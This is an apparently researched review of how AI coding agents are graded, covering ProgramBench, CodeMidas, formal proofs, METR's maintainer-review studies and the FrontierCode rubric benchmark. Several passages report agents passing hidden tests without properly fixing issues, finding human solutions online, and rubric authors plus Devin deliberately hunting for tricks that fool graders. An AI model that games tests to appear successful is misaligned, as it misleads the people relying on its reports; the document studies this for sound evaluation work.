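Two programs can behave identically while one is much harder to maintain. Yang and colleagues compared the agents' source code with the originals, using only the 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of their tests. The agents wrote much less code, with a median of 1,173 lines compared with 3,068, and put it in fewer files, with a median of 3 compared with 15. Copies written by the four models they examined more closely had only 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals, and the functions were 8% to 62% longer on average.

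Some agents also revised very little. GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in one step, and in 39.5% of its attempts it never changed a file after creating it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built its programs up gradually, changing existing files an average of 18 times per attempt.

These differences don't prove that the agents' code is worse. A copy that fails a quarter of the tests may be short because features are missing, and the originals may contain code that no test needs. But a few long files are usually harder for a team to divide up and change than many small ones, and the agents had no reason to avoid them. ProgramBench gives the same score to a well-organised program and a tangled one if their outputs match. It doesn't measure speed or memory use either, so a copy could be far slower than the original and still pass. Speed, at least, would be easy to add to an automatic grader,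 which could time each copy as it runs.

### CodeMidas: making training tasks from source code

Training needs thousands of tasks, while a benchmark needs only a few hundred. Most methods of making tasks depend on records, such as issues and merged fixes, that many projects lack. Ye, Li and colleagues, most of them at the electronics company Xiaomi, describe a method in *CodeMidas* (2026) that needs only source code. It removes a working feature from a project, has an agent write it again, and uses the original as the answer key. AI agents carry out nearly every step of the method.

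An agent first looks for a feature with visible results that people can use from outside, such as a command or a library function. It deletes the feature's core code and adjusts the rest of the project into a sensible starting point. It then writes a task description that covers the inputs, the expected behaviour and the names of any public functions, but leaves the internal design to whoever attempts the task. The deleted code becomes the reference solution.

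Next, the agent lists the requirements in the description, chooses inputs for each one, runs the original code on them and records the results. Its tests must check only what the description asks for. If the description requires a certain type of error but not a particular message, the test checks the type and ignores the wording. This avoids false rejections like the "duplicate unit" one in the `parse_duration` example. The agent reviews every check for demands that the description doesn't support. It rejects the whole task if a test depends on a private function name and can't be rewritten to check behaviour instead.

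Each task then goes through six trial runs in fresh containers. The tests must fail both times on the project with the missing feature and pass all four times on the reference solution. This catches tests that fail at random. It doesn't show how the tests treat solutions that differ from the reference, so Ye and colleagues also had agents attempt the tasks, and filtered them in three ways:

- **Leaks.** An agent searches the workspace for leftover copies of the deleted code. If it finds a way to skip the real work, the task is dropped.
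- **Wrong verdicts.** An agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewing agent judges each solution against the description. A task is dropped if its tests accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one.
- **Uniform results.** A strong model makes several attempts, and the task survives only if some pass and some fail.

If every attempt at a task gets the same result, the task may be too easy or too hard, its tests may be weak, or its description may omit something. Such a task is of little use in training, which works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. The check for wrong verdicts depends on the reviewing agent, which may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the tests. None of the filters would catch a bug in the original feature if the description presented it as intended behaviour.

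This produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 open-source codebases, in 23 programming languages. The median reference solution is 142 lines long, and about two thirds of the solutions involve more than one file. Ye and colleagues used the tasks to train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model with an all-or-nothing reward. The model's score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, the benchmark with hand-written behavioural tests, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. On ProgramBench, the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. None of these benchmarks' tasks were in the training set, and ProgramBench tasks require rebuilding a whole program, which is quite different from restoring one feature, as the training tasks do.

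To see how much the filtering mattered, the researchers trained the same model on smaller sets, and on about 8,000 tasks that had not gone through the cleaning, trial runs or filters. They tested each version on DeepSWE and on 200 CodeMidas tasks kept out of training.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | CodeMidas tasks kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
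| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |

A thousand filtered tasks gave slightly better results than eight thousand unfiltered ones. But on SWE-bench Pro, the full filtered set beat the unfiltered one by only 0.6 points. Faulty tests in that benchmark may have hidden some of the improvement.

Training also changed how the agent worked. Before its first edit, it read or searched the code an average of 40 times late in training, up from 27 early on. It also ran a wider variety of checks after its last edit. On the same task, attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often. These habits are useful to any engineer, and training didn't reward them directly. Ye and colleagues didn't measure whether the code became easier to maintain.

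### Formal proofs cover every input

Even 14,645 tests, the most for any ProgramBench task, leave nearly all possible inputs untried. Formal verification avoids this gap with a mathematical proof that code meets a specification, a precise statement of what must be true when the code runs. A program called a proof checker examines every step. Its grades are highly repeatable, and nobody needs to understand how a model found the proof.

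Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs. They show that each one exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of Linux and one type of processor, RISC-V.

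The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let data overflow the memory set aside for it. A proof can't be completed while a fault remains, even a rare one that random inputs can miss for years.

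Anthropic could cover so many libraries because "it doesn't crash" is a reasonable demand of almost any program. But the demand is weak. The faulty version of `parse_duration` that reads "1 30m" as 7,800 seconds would still meet it, because it always ends with either a number or a proper error message. To rule that version out, somebody has to write down how the function should treat a number without a unit. A few programs already have a written specification. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data compression format, follows the format's published standard.

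A valid proof can be nearly worthless without a good specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs contained any statement about what the result should be. For the rest, the verifier confirmed more basic facts, such as that the code would eventually finish. Only 1.9% had a statement that used a definition from the separate specification, although Vempaty and colleagues note that a statement can be meaningful without one.

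Their own method requires that link to the specification, but on two sets of Rust programming exercises, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. One possible cause is a specification that is too weak. For example, if the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 meets it. A test with the list 5, 3, 7 would expose the mistake. Tests are therefore a useful complement to proofs, because they can catch errors in the specification itself.

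Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions behind it. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the Dafny results support their argument. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, adds that some properties can't be expressed in TLA+, a popular language for checking the designs of complex systems. A requirement such as "easy for a new colleague to understand" would be difficult to state precisely in any formal language.

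### Products with nothing to copy

Plenty of ordinary engineering does have an answer key. A team that moves a system to a new programming language, or makes it faster without changing its results, can compare the old and new versions on as many inputs as it likes. MiMo-V2.5's higher DeepSWE score suggests that training on such tasks can also improve a model's work on other tasks. But DeepSWE's tasks were new, so people had to decide what each change should do and write the tests by hand.

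A new product needs many more of these decisions. Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a command. The original always gives a definite result, but a product manager may never have considered the case, or may ask for something different after trying the first version. Until someone decides what should happen, there is no correct output to record in a test and no property to prove.

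## METR's reviews: would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

When maintainers review a pull request, they decide what the software should do where the original request left it open. They also judge qualities that can't be seen in the program's output, such as whether a colleague will be able to follow the code. METR compared this kind of review with hidden tests in August 2025 and again in March 2026. Both times, much of the code that passed the tests was not ready to merge.

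### August 2025: 18 tasks and no mergeable submissions

METR took 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. METR knew these times from its earlier trial of how AI tools affected experienced developers.

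The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. METR gave it the issue and a working copy of the project and told it to open a pull request. METR used the tests from the original pull requests as hidden tests. Because the agent had internet access, it sometimes found the human solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those attempts.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then picked one attempt per task at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was mergeable.

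| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests | Submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 of 11 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Too few tests for major parts of the task | 10 of 11 (91%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 8 of 9 (89%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 (73%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 of 11 (64%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

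Two of the tasks needed no documentation. Every submission had at least three of these faults. The hidden tests caught missing functionality, with one exception. The rates of the other four faults were much the same whether a submission passed or failed, so METR could infer little about them from a pass. However, four passing submissions is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing submissions were mergeable, a random sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about one time in 16.

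METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the developers had spent on an average task, so a passing submission could still save time if reading and understanding it took less than the difference. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its researchers, who were not the projects' maintainers, made them by comparing each submission with the human one.

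### A correct function with four kinds of fault

One of the stdlib-js tasks asked for a function, `sliceGraphemeClusters`, that returns part of a text, selected by position. A grapheme cluster is what a reader sees as a single character. For example, a family emoji looks like one character but consists of four person emoji joined by invisible codes, and an ordinary slicing function can split it. The human author's 26 tests cover emoji, Hindi and Chinese text, negative positions, and positions beyond the end of the text.

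The agent's function passed all 26, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version, but it had every fault in the table except the first. The project already had a function that counts grapheme clusters, but the agent wrote its own helper that lists every boundary between them. It also added type checks that METR considered redundant. The code sets `count` to the number of boundaries plus one, then checks whether `count` is zero, which it never can be. A test that checks only the function's output can't detect a line that has no effect. METR estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes.

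The opposite happened with a task from hypothesis, a tool that generates example values for a given data type. The task was to add support for type aliases, which are new names for existing types. The agent's solution added two lines and had no formatting or quality problems. But it ignored any rules that users had registered for generating an alias's values, so it failed two tests. METR estimated that fixing it would take 20 minutes. By that estimate, it needed about as much work as the correct function before it could be merged, though a test-based grader would give the correct function full marks and this solution zero.

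### METR's hypothesis about automatically scored work

METR suggested that the gap could come from training models on automatic scores. If this training mainly improves what the scores cover, models should become better at work that a program can score than at work it can't. Most benchmarks are also scored automatically, so they would test what models do best and exaggerate how useful the models are.

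This might help explain two of METR's own results that seemed hard to reconcile. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on benchmark tasks that take a person about an hour. Yet in METR's trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down on work that included many tasks of that length.

The August study fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, since METR examined a single model and had no differently trained version to compare it with. Some of the faults also have a simpler explanation. The agent's instructions were to resolve the issue, test its solution and run the project's formatting checks, with no mention of documentation. A capable newcomer with the same instructions might also have left it out.

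Formatting fits poorly with the simplest form of the hypothesis. A linter can easily score it, and METR had told the agent to run the checks, but three of the four passing submissions still had formatting or type errors. If training explains this, the agent's performance depends on which qualities the reward included, not which ones a program could have scored.

METR left open how long the gap would last. Agents made decent but incomplete progress on tests, documentation and style, and METR thought these might be improving as fast as core functionality, but from a lower starting point. It added that the gap need not be a fundamental barrier if model judges can give useful rewards for these qualities.

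### March 2026: maintainers review the code

For its next study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. SWE-bench Verified includes tasks from all three projects, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents and 47 by people. Epoch AI had already run the agents, which used five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The tasks were much smaller than those in the August study, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500.

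METR put each change into a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time. The maintainers either accepted the change or asked for more work. If they asked for more, they gave the main reason, and they also rated how close the change was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%.

METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the pull requests, but not which ones. Many reviewers hold AI-written code to a different standard. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 64.9% reported trusting AI-written pull requests less at the outset and 61.1% requiring more evidence before approving them. Hiding the source reduces this bias but may not remove it. As METR acknowledges, a maintainer might recognise patterns typical of AI-written code, or remember a human change that the project had merged.

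METR assumed that maintainers would reject every AI submission that failed the hidden tests. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing submissions for 27 issues, and they found only one issue where the tests had wrongly rejected a solution. Adjusting for that error rate of one in 27 barely changed METR's results. OpenAI's audit had found far more unfair tests, though neither OpenAI nor METR drew a random sample.

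### Correcting for reviewers who disagree

The projects had merged all 47 of the human changes, but METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human changes 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. Without a correction, this strictness would make the AI agents look weaker than they are.

METR corrects each model's acceptance rate by dividing it by 68%. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, 60 of its solutions pass the tests, and maintainers accept 34 of those.

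corrected acceptance = 34% ÷ 68% = 50%

The test score stays at 60% because every human change passes the tests. The gap between tests and maintainers therefore shrinks from 26 points to 10.

The calculation treats the maintainers as a grader with a known error rate. If *p* is the share of a model's solutions that are as good as a merged human change, and maintainers accept 68% of those and none of the others, they will accept 0.68 × *p* in all. Dividing by 0.68 recovers *p*. But maintainers may also accept some work that they shouldn't. If they accepted 10% of it, the same 34% would mean that

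*p* = (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10) = 41%

In that case, METR's correction would be too generous to the models. If maintainers recognised some of the old human changes and approved them without careful review, the 68% would be too high and the correction too harsh.

The 68% is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The usual formula for a sample of that size gives a plausible range of 55% to 81% for the true rate, which would put the corrected score in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

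### What the maintainers rejected

After the correction, test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than maintainer acceptance. The standard error was 2.7 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' strictness.

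The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' corrected scores were still about half their test scores.

Maintainers rejected some changes for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change broke something else in the project or didn't properly fix the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu, who had looked only for incorrect behaviour, estimated that false passes inflated scores on the same benchmark by about six points. METR's gap is much larger, probably partly because its standard also covers quality.

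The models differed in what they got wrong. Maintainers accepted many more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions than of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but they also found that more of its solutions passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. They accepted only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's solutions than of 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them with poor-quality code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

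METR also expressed the difference in time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs to do the tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calculated one horizon from the hidden tests and another from the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Time horizon by hidden tests | Time horizon by maintainer acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
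| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The test results showed GPT-5 handling tasks about ten times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could, but the two models were level when maintainers decided what to merge. The exact horizons in minutes are unreliable, because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. METR is confident only that tests overstate the horizon by a large amount.

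### Did acceptance improve more slowly?

If METR's hypothesis is right, maintainer acceptance should rise more slowly than test scores as training continues. METR fitted a straight line to each set of results against the models' release dates and found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is less than two standard errors and could easily be due to chance. METR calls the result weak evidence, and it also depends heavily on what goes into the calculation.

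| Results included | How much more slowly acceptance rose, in points a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, corrected | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, uncorrected | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The negative figure for scikit-learn means that acceptance there rose faster than test scores. "Leading models" are those that performed best when they came out, which excludes only GPT-5. Without GPT-5, more than half of the difference disappears and the uncertainty doubles. Five models are also too few to tell steady progress from a single jump followed by a plateau.

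Whether acceptance lagged also depends on how one measures growth, because acceptance rose more slowly than test scores in percentage points but not relative to its average level. METR's correction changes the acceptance rates but not the test scores, so the underlying rates can be calculated from the corrected and uncorrected figures. Test scores averaged about 58% and must have risen by about 28 points a year, or roughly 50% of their average. Corrected acceptance averaged about 33% and must have risen by about 18 points a year, or roughly 55% of its average.

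The March study therefore gives little support to METR's hypothesis about the pace of improvement, though it leaves no doubt about the size of the gap. Between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, more solutions passed the tests while acceptance hardly changed, which fits the hypothesis. But Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, which hidden tests don't reward. That improvement may have been a by-product of training on tests, or Anthropic may have trained for it in some other way. METR's results can't show which.

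### How realistic the reviews were

METR doesn't regard the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas a human developer would normally revise the change and submit it again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. It suggests that a future study compare how long agents and people take to reach a finished, accepted change, which would be more realistic.

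Projects normally run tests and linters automatically on every pull request, but METR couldn't keep these working on such old versions of the code. It told the maintainers that the changes had passed a test-based grader and asked them to review the code without the usual checks. In ordinary work, an agent could have read the linter's warnings and fixed the formatting before anyone reviewed the code.

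Other choices favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from their submissions and asked maintainers not to penalise missing tests, which had been the only fault that all four passing submissions shared in August. In a real review, the maintainers might have asked for tests before accepting some of the changes they approved here.

Maintainers saw several solutions to the same issue, which might have made them harsher or more lenient over time. METR compared earlier and later reviews of the same issues and found no sign of either. METR used only one agent design and one benchmark, and it notes that open-source projects may change their standards as agents write more of the code.

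Repeating such a study is expensive because METR paid the maintainers by the hour to judge 343 changes. Later benchmarks such as FrontierCode are therefore designed to automate the maintainers' judgement.

### Evidence from newer models

The newest model in the March study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. As of late November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter research updates, included no repeat of the study with newer models. Two studies from that month examined related questions with 2026 models, but neither had maintainers review the code.

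Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied a common complaint about quality, that agents change more than they need to. They collected 6,728 passing solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks by 18 models, whose scores ranged from 64.0% to 89.4%. They then undid each block of changed code in turn, reran the hidden tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

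The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers did, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. Agents and developers differed little in how much of their code was necessary. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's solution were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% for the developers. A stronger check, which also tried other inputs, put the developers 4.5 points ahead, but it tends to favour them because it uses their own solution as a guide to which behaviour matters.

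These agents also wrote tests more often than METR's 2025 agent did. They added or changed a test file in 81.5% of their solutions. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in a sample of the solutions, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, not far below the 77.1% that the hidden tests caught. Automated checks like these can't measure whether a maintainer would find the code readable, but the results suggest that missing tests are a less common fault than in August 2025.

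However, models with better test scores didn't tend to write leaner code. Across the 18 models, the share of needed code had almost no correlation with the score on SWE-bench Verified (−0.10, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). On the longer tasks of DeepSWE, models with higher scores tended to leave more unneeded code (−0.59). This roughly fits METR's hypothesis about qualities that tests don't reward, although comparing different companies' models can't show how training on tests affected any one of them.

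The other study followed pull requests in ordinary use. In June 2026, a US export directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users moved to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 points higher with Fable 5, with a plausible range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Five other upgrades, each worth between 5 and 18 points on SWE-bench Pro, did not significantly raise that share either.

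A merge meant much less here than an acceptance did in METR's study. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Developers who later upgraded were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate. Hua acknowledges that the estimates are too small if the models differ mainly in ways that an independent reviewer would notice.

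## FrontierCode: a maintainer's standards written as a rubric

FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It is meant to collect maintainers' judgement once and reuse it for every new model. Maintainers write down what they would look for when reviewing a particular change, and programs and model judges then check any number of attempts against that list. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a profile of Cognition as a customer, the company had seen models do very well on a benchmark and then fail as soon as its engineers tried to use them.

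*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition released on 8 June 2026. It has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects chose the tasks, drawing on chains of pull requests and on freeform requests. They also decided what "mergeable" means in their own projects.

The agent gets a short task description, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style. Providing the guidelines makes it easier to tell whether an agent can't meet a standard or didn't know about it, as was possible in METR's August 2025 study. The guidelines are general, so the agent still has to work out what the maintainer wants from the particular change.

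### Six qualities and how the grader checks them

| Quality | What the maintainer wants to know | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Does the change solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a model first adapts on complex tasks |
| Regression safety | Does anything else break? | Shell commands, which must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Does the code build and follow the formatting rules? | Shell commands, as above |
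| Test correctness | Do the agent's own tests capture the new behaviour? | The agent's tests run on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Does the change touch only what it needs to? | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a model's help |
| Code quality | Does the code follow the project's conventions, and can others read it? | A model judge reads the change |

Ordinary hidden tests and shell commands work much as they do in SWE-bench. The other methods are less familiar.

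To check the agent's tests, the grader runs them on the project as it was before the change. Suppose the agent fixing `parse_duration` adds a test that "1h 30m" gives 5,400. The old function returns 3,600, so the test fails, as it should. A test that checked only whether the function returns a number would pass on the old code, and the agent would fail the criterion. This check takes little compute and is highly repeatable, but it is easy to pass. A test that imports a helper function the agent has just created will fail on the old code whatever else it checks. The check also can't identify a good regression test, such as one that "90m" still gives 5,400, because that test passes on both versions. Planting small bugs in the new code, as Goel and colleagues did, is more demanding, because the tests then have to detect faults in code that mostly works.

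A scope check can list the files that an agent may change, must leave alone or must delete. It can also cap the number of changed files or lines, or the growth of the code. If a limit covers only part of a file, such as a single function, a model checks whether the edits stay inside that part. The numerical limits need no judgement during grading, but the maintainer has to guess in advance how large a good solution might be. A limit that is too tight will reject a valid but longer solution, and one that counts test files could penalise an agent for testing thoroughly.

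Adapting the tests is a remedy for narrow tests, the most common fault found in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. A tool called mutagent has a language model edit the tests to match the agent's solution before they run. In pylint-4551, it could replace `get_annotation` in the test file with the name the agent chose, so that the tests could go on to check the diagrams. The tool can also edit the agent's code instead. After the edits, the tests give a definite result. But a model that edited too freely could fix a bug in the agent's code or loosen a test, which could let an incorrect solution pass.

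For code quality, a model judge scores the change using an instruction written for that task, and the score must reach a set threshold. Each instruction concerns one change in one project, so the judge does not have to decide whether code is good in general.

### Blocking criteria and a score worked by hand

Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover problems that would stop them from merging the change, such as wrong behaviour, poor performance or edits to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover qualities they would prefer but might not insist on, such as style and readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the combined weight of all the criteria it meets.

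An invented rubric for `parse_duration` shows how this works with two patches (sets of code changes):

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests pass | Blocker | 30 | Met | Met |
| Existing tests and linter pass | Blocker | 20 | Met | Met |
| Agent's tests fail on the old code | Blocker | 15 | Met | Met |
| Only the parser and its tests change | Blocker | 10 | Met | Not met |
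| Code reuses the project's text-cleaning helper | Non-blocker | 15 | Not met | Met |
| Names and comments are clear | Non-blocker | 10 | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | **100** | **85%** | **0%** |

Patch A scores 85 (30 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 10). Patch B meets criteria worth 90 points but scores zero because it also changed an unrelated file. If the maintainer had made scope a non-blocker, B would have outscored A.

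Cognition reports both this score and a pass rate, the share of solutions that clear every blocker. Suppose an agent attempts the task five times and scores 100%, 85%, 85%, 0% and 0%. Its pass rate is 60%, but its average score is 54%. A FrontierCode score is therefore usually somewhat lower than the share of solutions that are mergeable under the rubric.

### Two patches that print the same warning

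One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, shows how much can depend on a blocker. The program prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the output channel for errors and warnings. The agent must then use it for every warning in the project.

Some warnings are several lines long. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function. With invented wording, that looks like this:

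```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only and sent the others straight to `std::cerr`, C++'s name for standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the program's output can't distinguish them. But if the maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first version will send the whole message there. The second version will send only the first line to the file, and the second line will still appear on the screen, without the warning it belongs to.

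The rubric makes the first style a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patch gets zero. The maintainer has a good reason to prefer that style, and the task called for using the function throughout. Another maintainer might still have merged the patch and tidied it up later, or made the criterion a non-blocker, which would have left the patch with most of its marks. The Context's *FrontierCode*, a critique of the benchmark, argues that the rubric as a whole measures whether these maintainers would merge a change into their own projects, and that other maintainers would choose different blockers and weights.

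A grader could test for this preference by replacing `LOG_WARNING()` with a version that writes to a file, running the program and checking where each line ends up. Such a test would cover only future changes that somebody has anticipated, but it would depend less on taste.

### Cheating on purpose to test the rubric

Rubrics are harder to check than tests. To check a test, a reviewer can look at one solution and decide whether it deserved to pass. Under a rubric, two working solutions may deserve different scores, so the reviewer also has to check whether the better one scored higher.

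Lu and colleagues have each task's author check the rubric, first by giving a reason for every criterion. Next, the author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, while Devin looks for further tricks. Any success exposes a gap that would cause false passes. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If the grader fails it, the rubric is too rigid. Finally, the author writes four solutions of different quality, aimed at scores from 0% to 100%, to see whether the rubric can separate them.

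An experienced team leader and a Cognition researcher then review the task, and most tasks go through several revisions. Researchers also solve a random subset themselves to check whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

These steps go far beyond the minimum check of running a grader on the reference solution. However, the same person writes the rubric, the alternative solution and the four calibration solutions, so the steps mainly test whether the rubric expresses that person's judgement. A second maintainer of the same project might disagree, as METR's maintainers often did with their projects' past decisions. A stronger check would compare the rubric's decisions on new patches with those of other maintainers who reviewed the patches without seeing the scores.

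### What the 81% refers to

Lu and colleagues describe FrontierCode's most prominent accuracy claim, a figure of 81%, in two ways. In their summary, they write that its false positive rate (the rate of false passes) is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Later they write that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", where they count both false passes and false rejections as misclassifications.

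The two claims can be very different. At the error rates that Datacurve reported for SWE-bench Pro, grading 100 wrong solutions and 100 correct ones would produce an average of 8.5 false passes and 24 false rejections, or 32.5 errors. If FrontierCode cut only the false passes by 81%, 1.6 false passes and all 24 false rejections would remain, or 25.6 errors. If it cut all errors by 81%, only 6.2 would remain.

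Both descriptions also depend on what counts as a wrong solution. A reviewer can check behaviour by running the code. For a criterion such as idiomatic use of `LOG_WARNING()`, the maintainer who wrote it decides what counts, so an error rate measures how faithfully the grader applies the rule, not whether the rule is good.

Outsiders can't easily check the figure, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning the answers in training. It offers to evaluate other companies' models instead. The precaution is reasonable, since contamination was one of the main problems with SWE-bench Verified. But outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro because they could read its public tasks. The Context argues that a benchmark built on subjective judgement needs outside audits more than most benchmarks do.

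### Forty hours for each task

The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. For 150 tasks, that is over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person, and it may not include all of the Cognition reviewers' time. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, each task would cost at least $4,000, twice the top of the usual price range that Barber and Denain reported for training tasks.

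A rubric can still take less human time than reviewing by hand if it grades enough attempts. If a maintainer needs half an hour to review one attempt, the 40 hours spent writing a rubric would be enough for 80 reviews. Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning-effort setting, so eight models with two settings each would reach 80 attempts per task. In the training run described earlier, human review would take four times as long as writing the rubric. The rubric would save most of that time if its scores stayed reliable while a model trained on them, though running the tests and the model judge would still take compute.

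This approach is hard to use for training, which needs many different tasks. A criterion about `LOG_WARNING()` is useless for the next task, so someone has to write a new rubric each time. At 40 hours each, the 5,545 tasks in CodeMidas would take about 222,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work. CodeMidas avoided this by having AI agents do nearly all the work, but its graders check only behaviour.

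### Results from June to September 2026

Cognition sorted the tasks by difficulty into three overlapping sets and reported each model's score at the effort setting where it scored highest. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three sets, and Kimi K2.6 was the best open-source model.

| Model | Hardest 50 tasks (Diamond) | Hardest 100 (Main) | All 150 (Extended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
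| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

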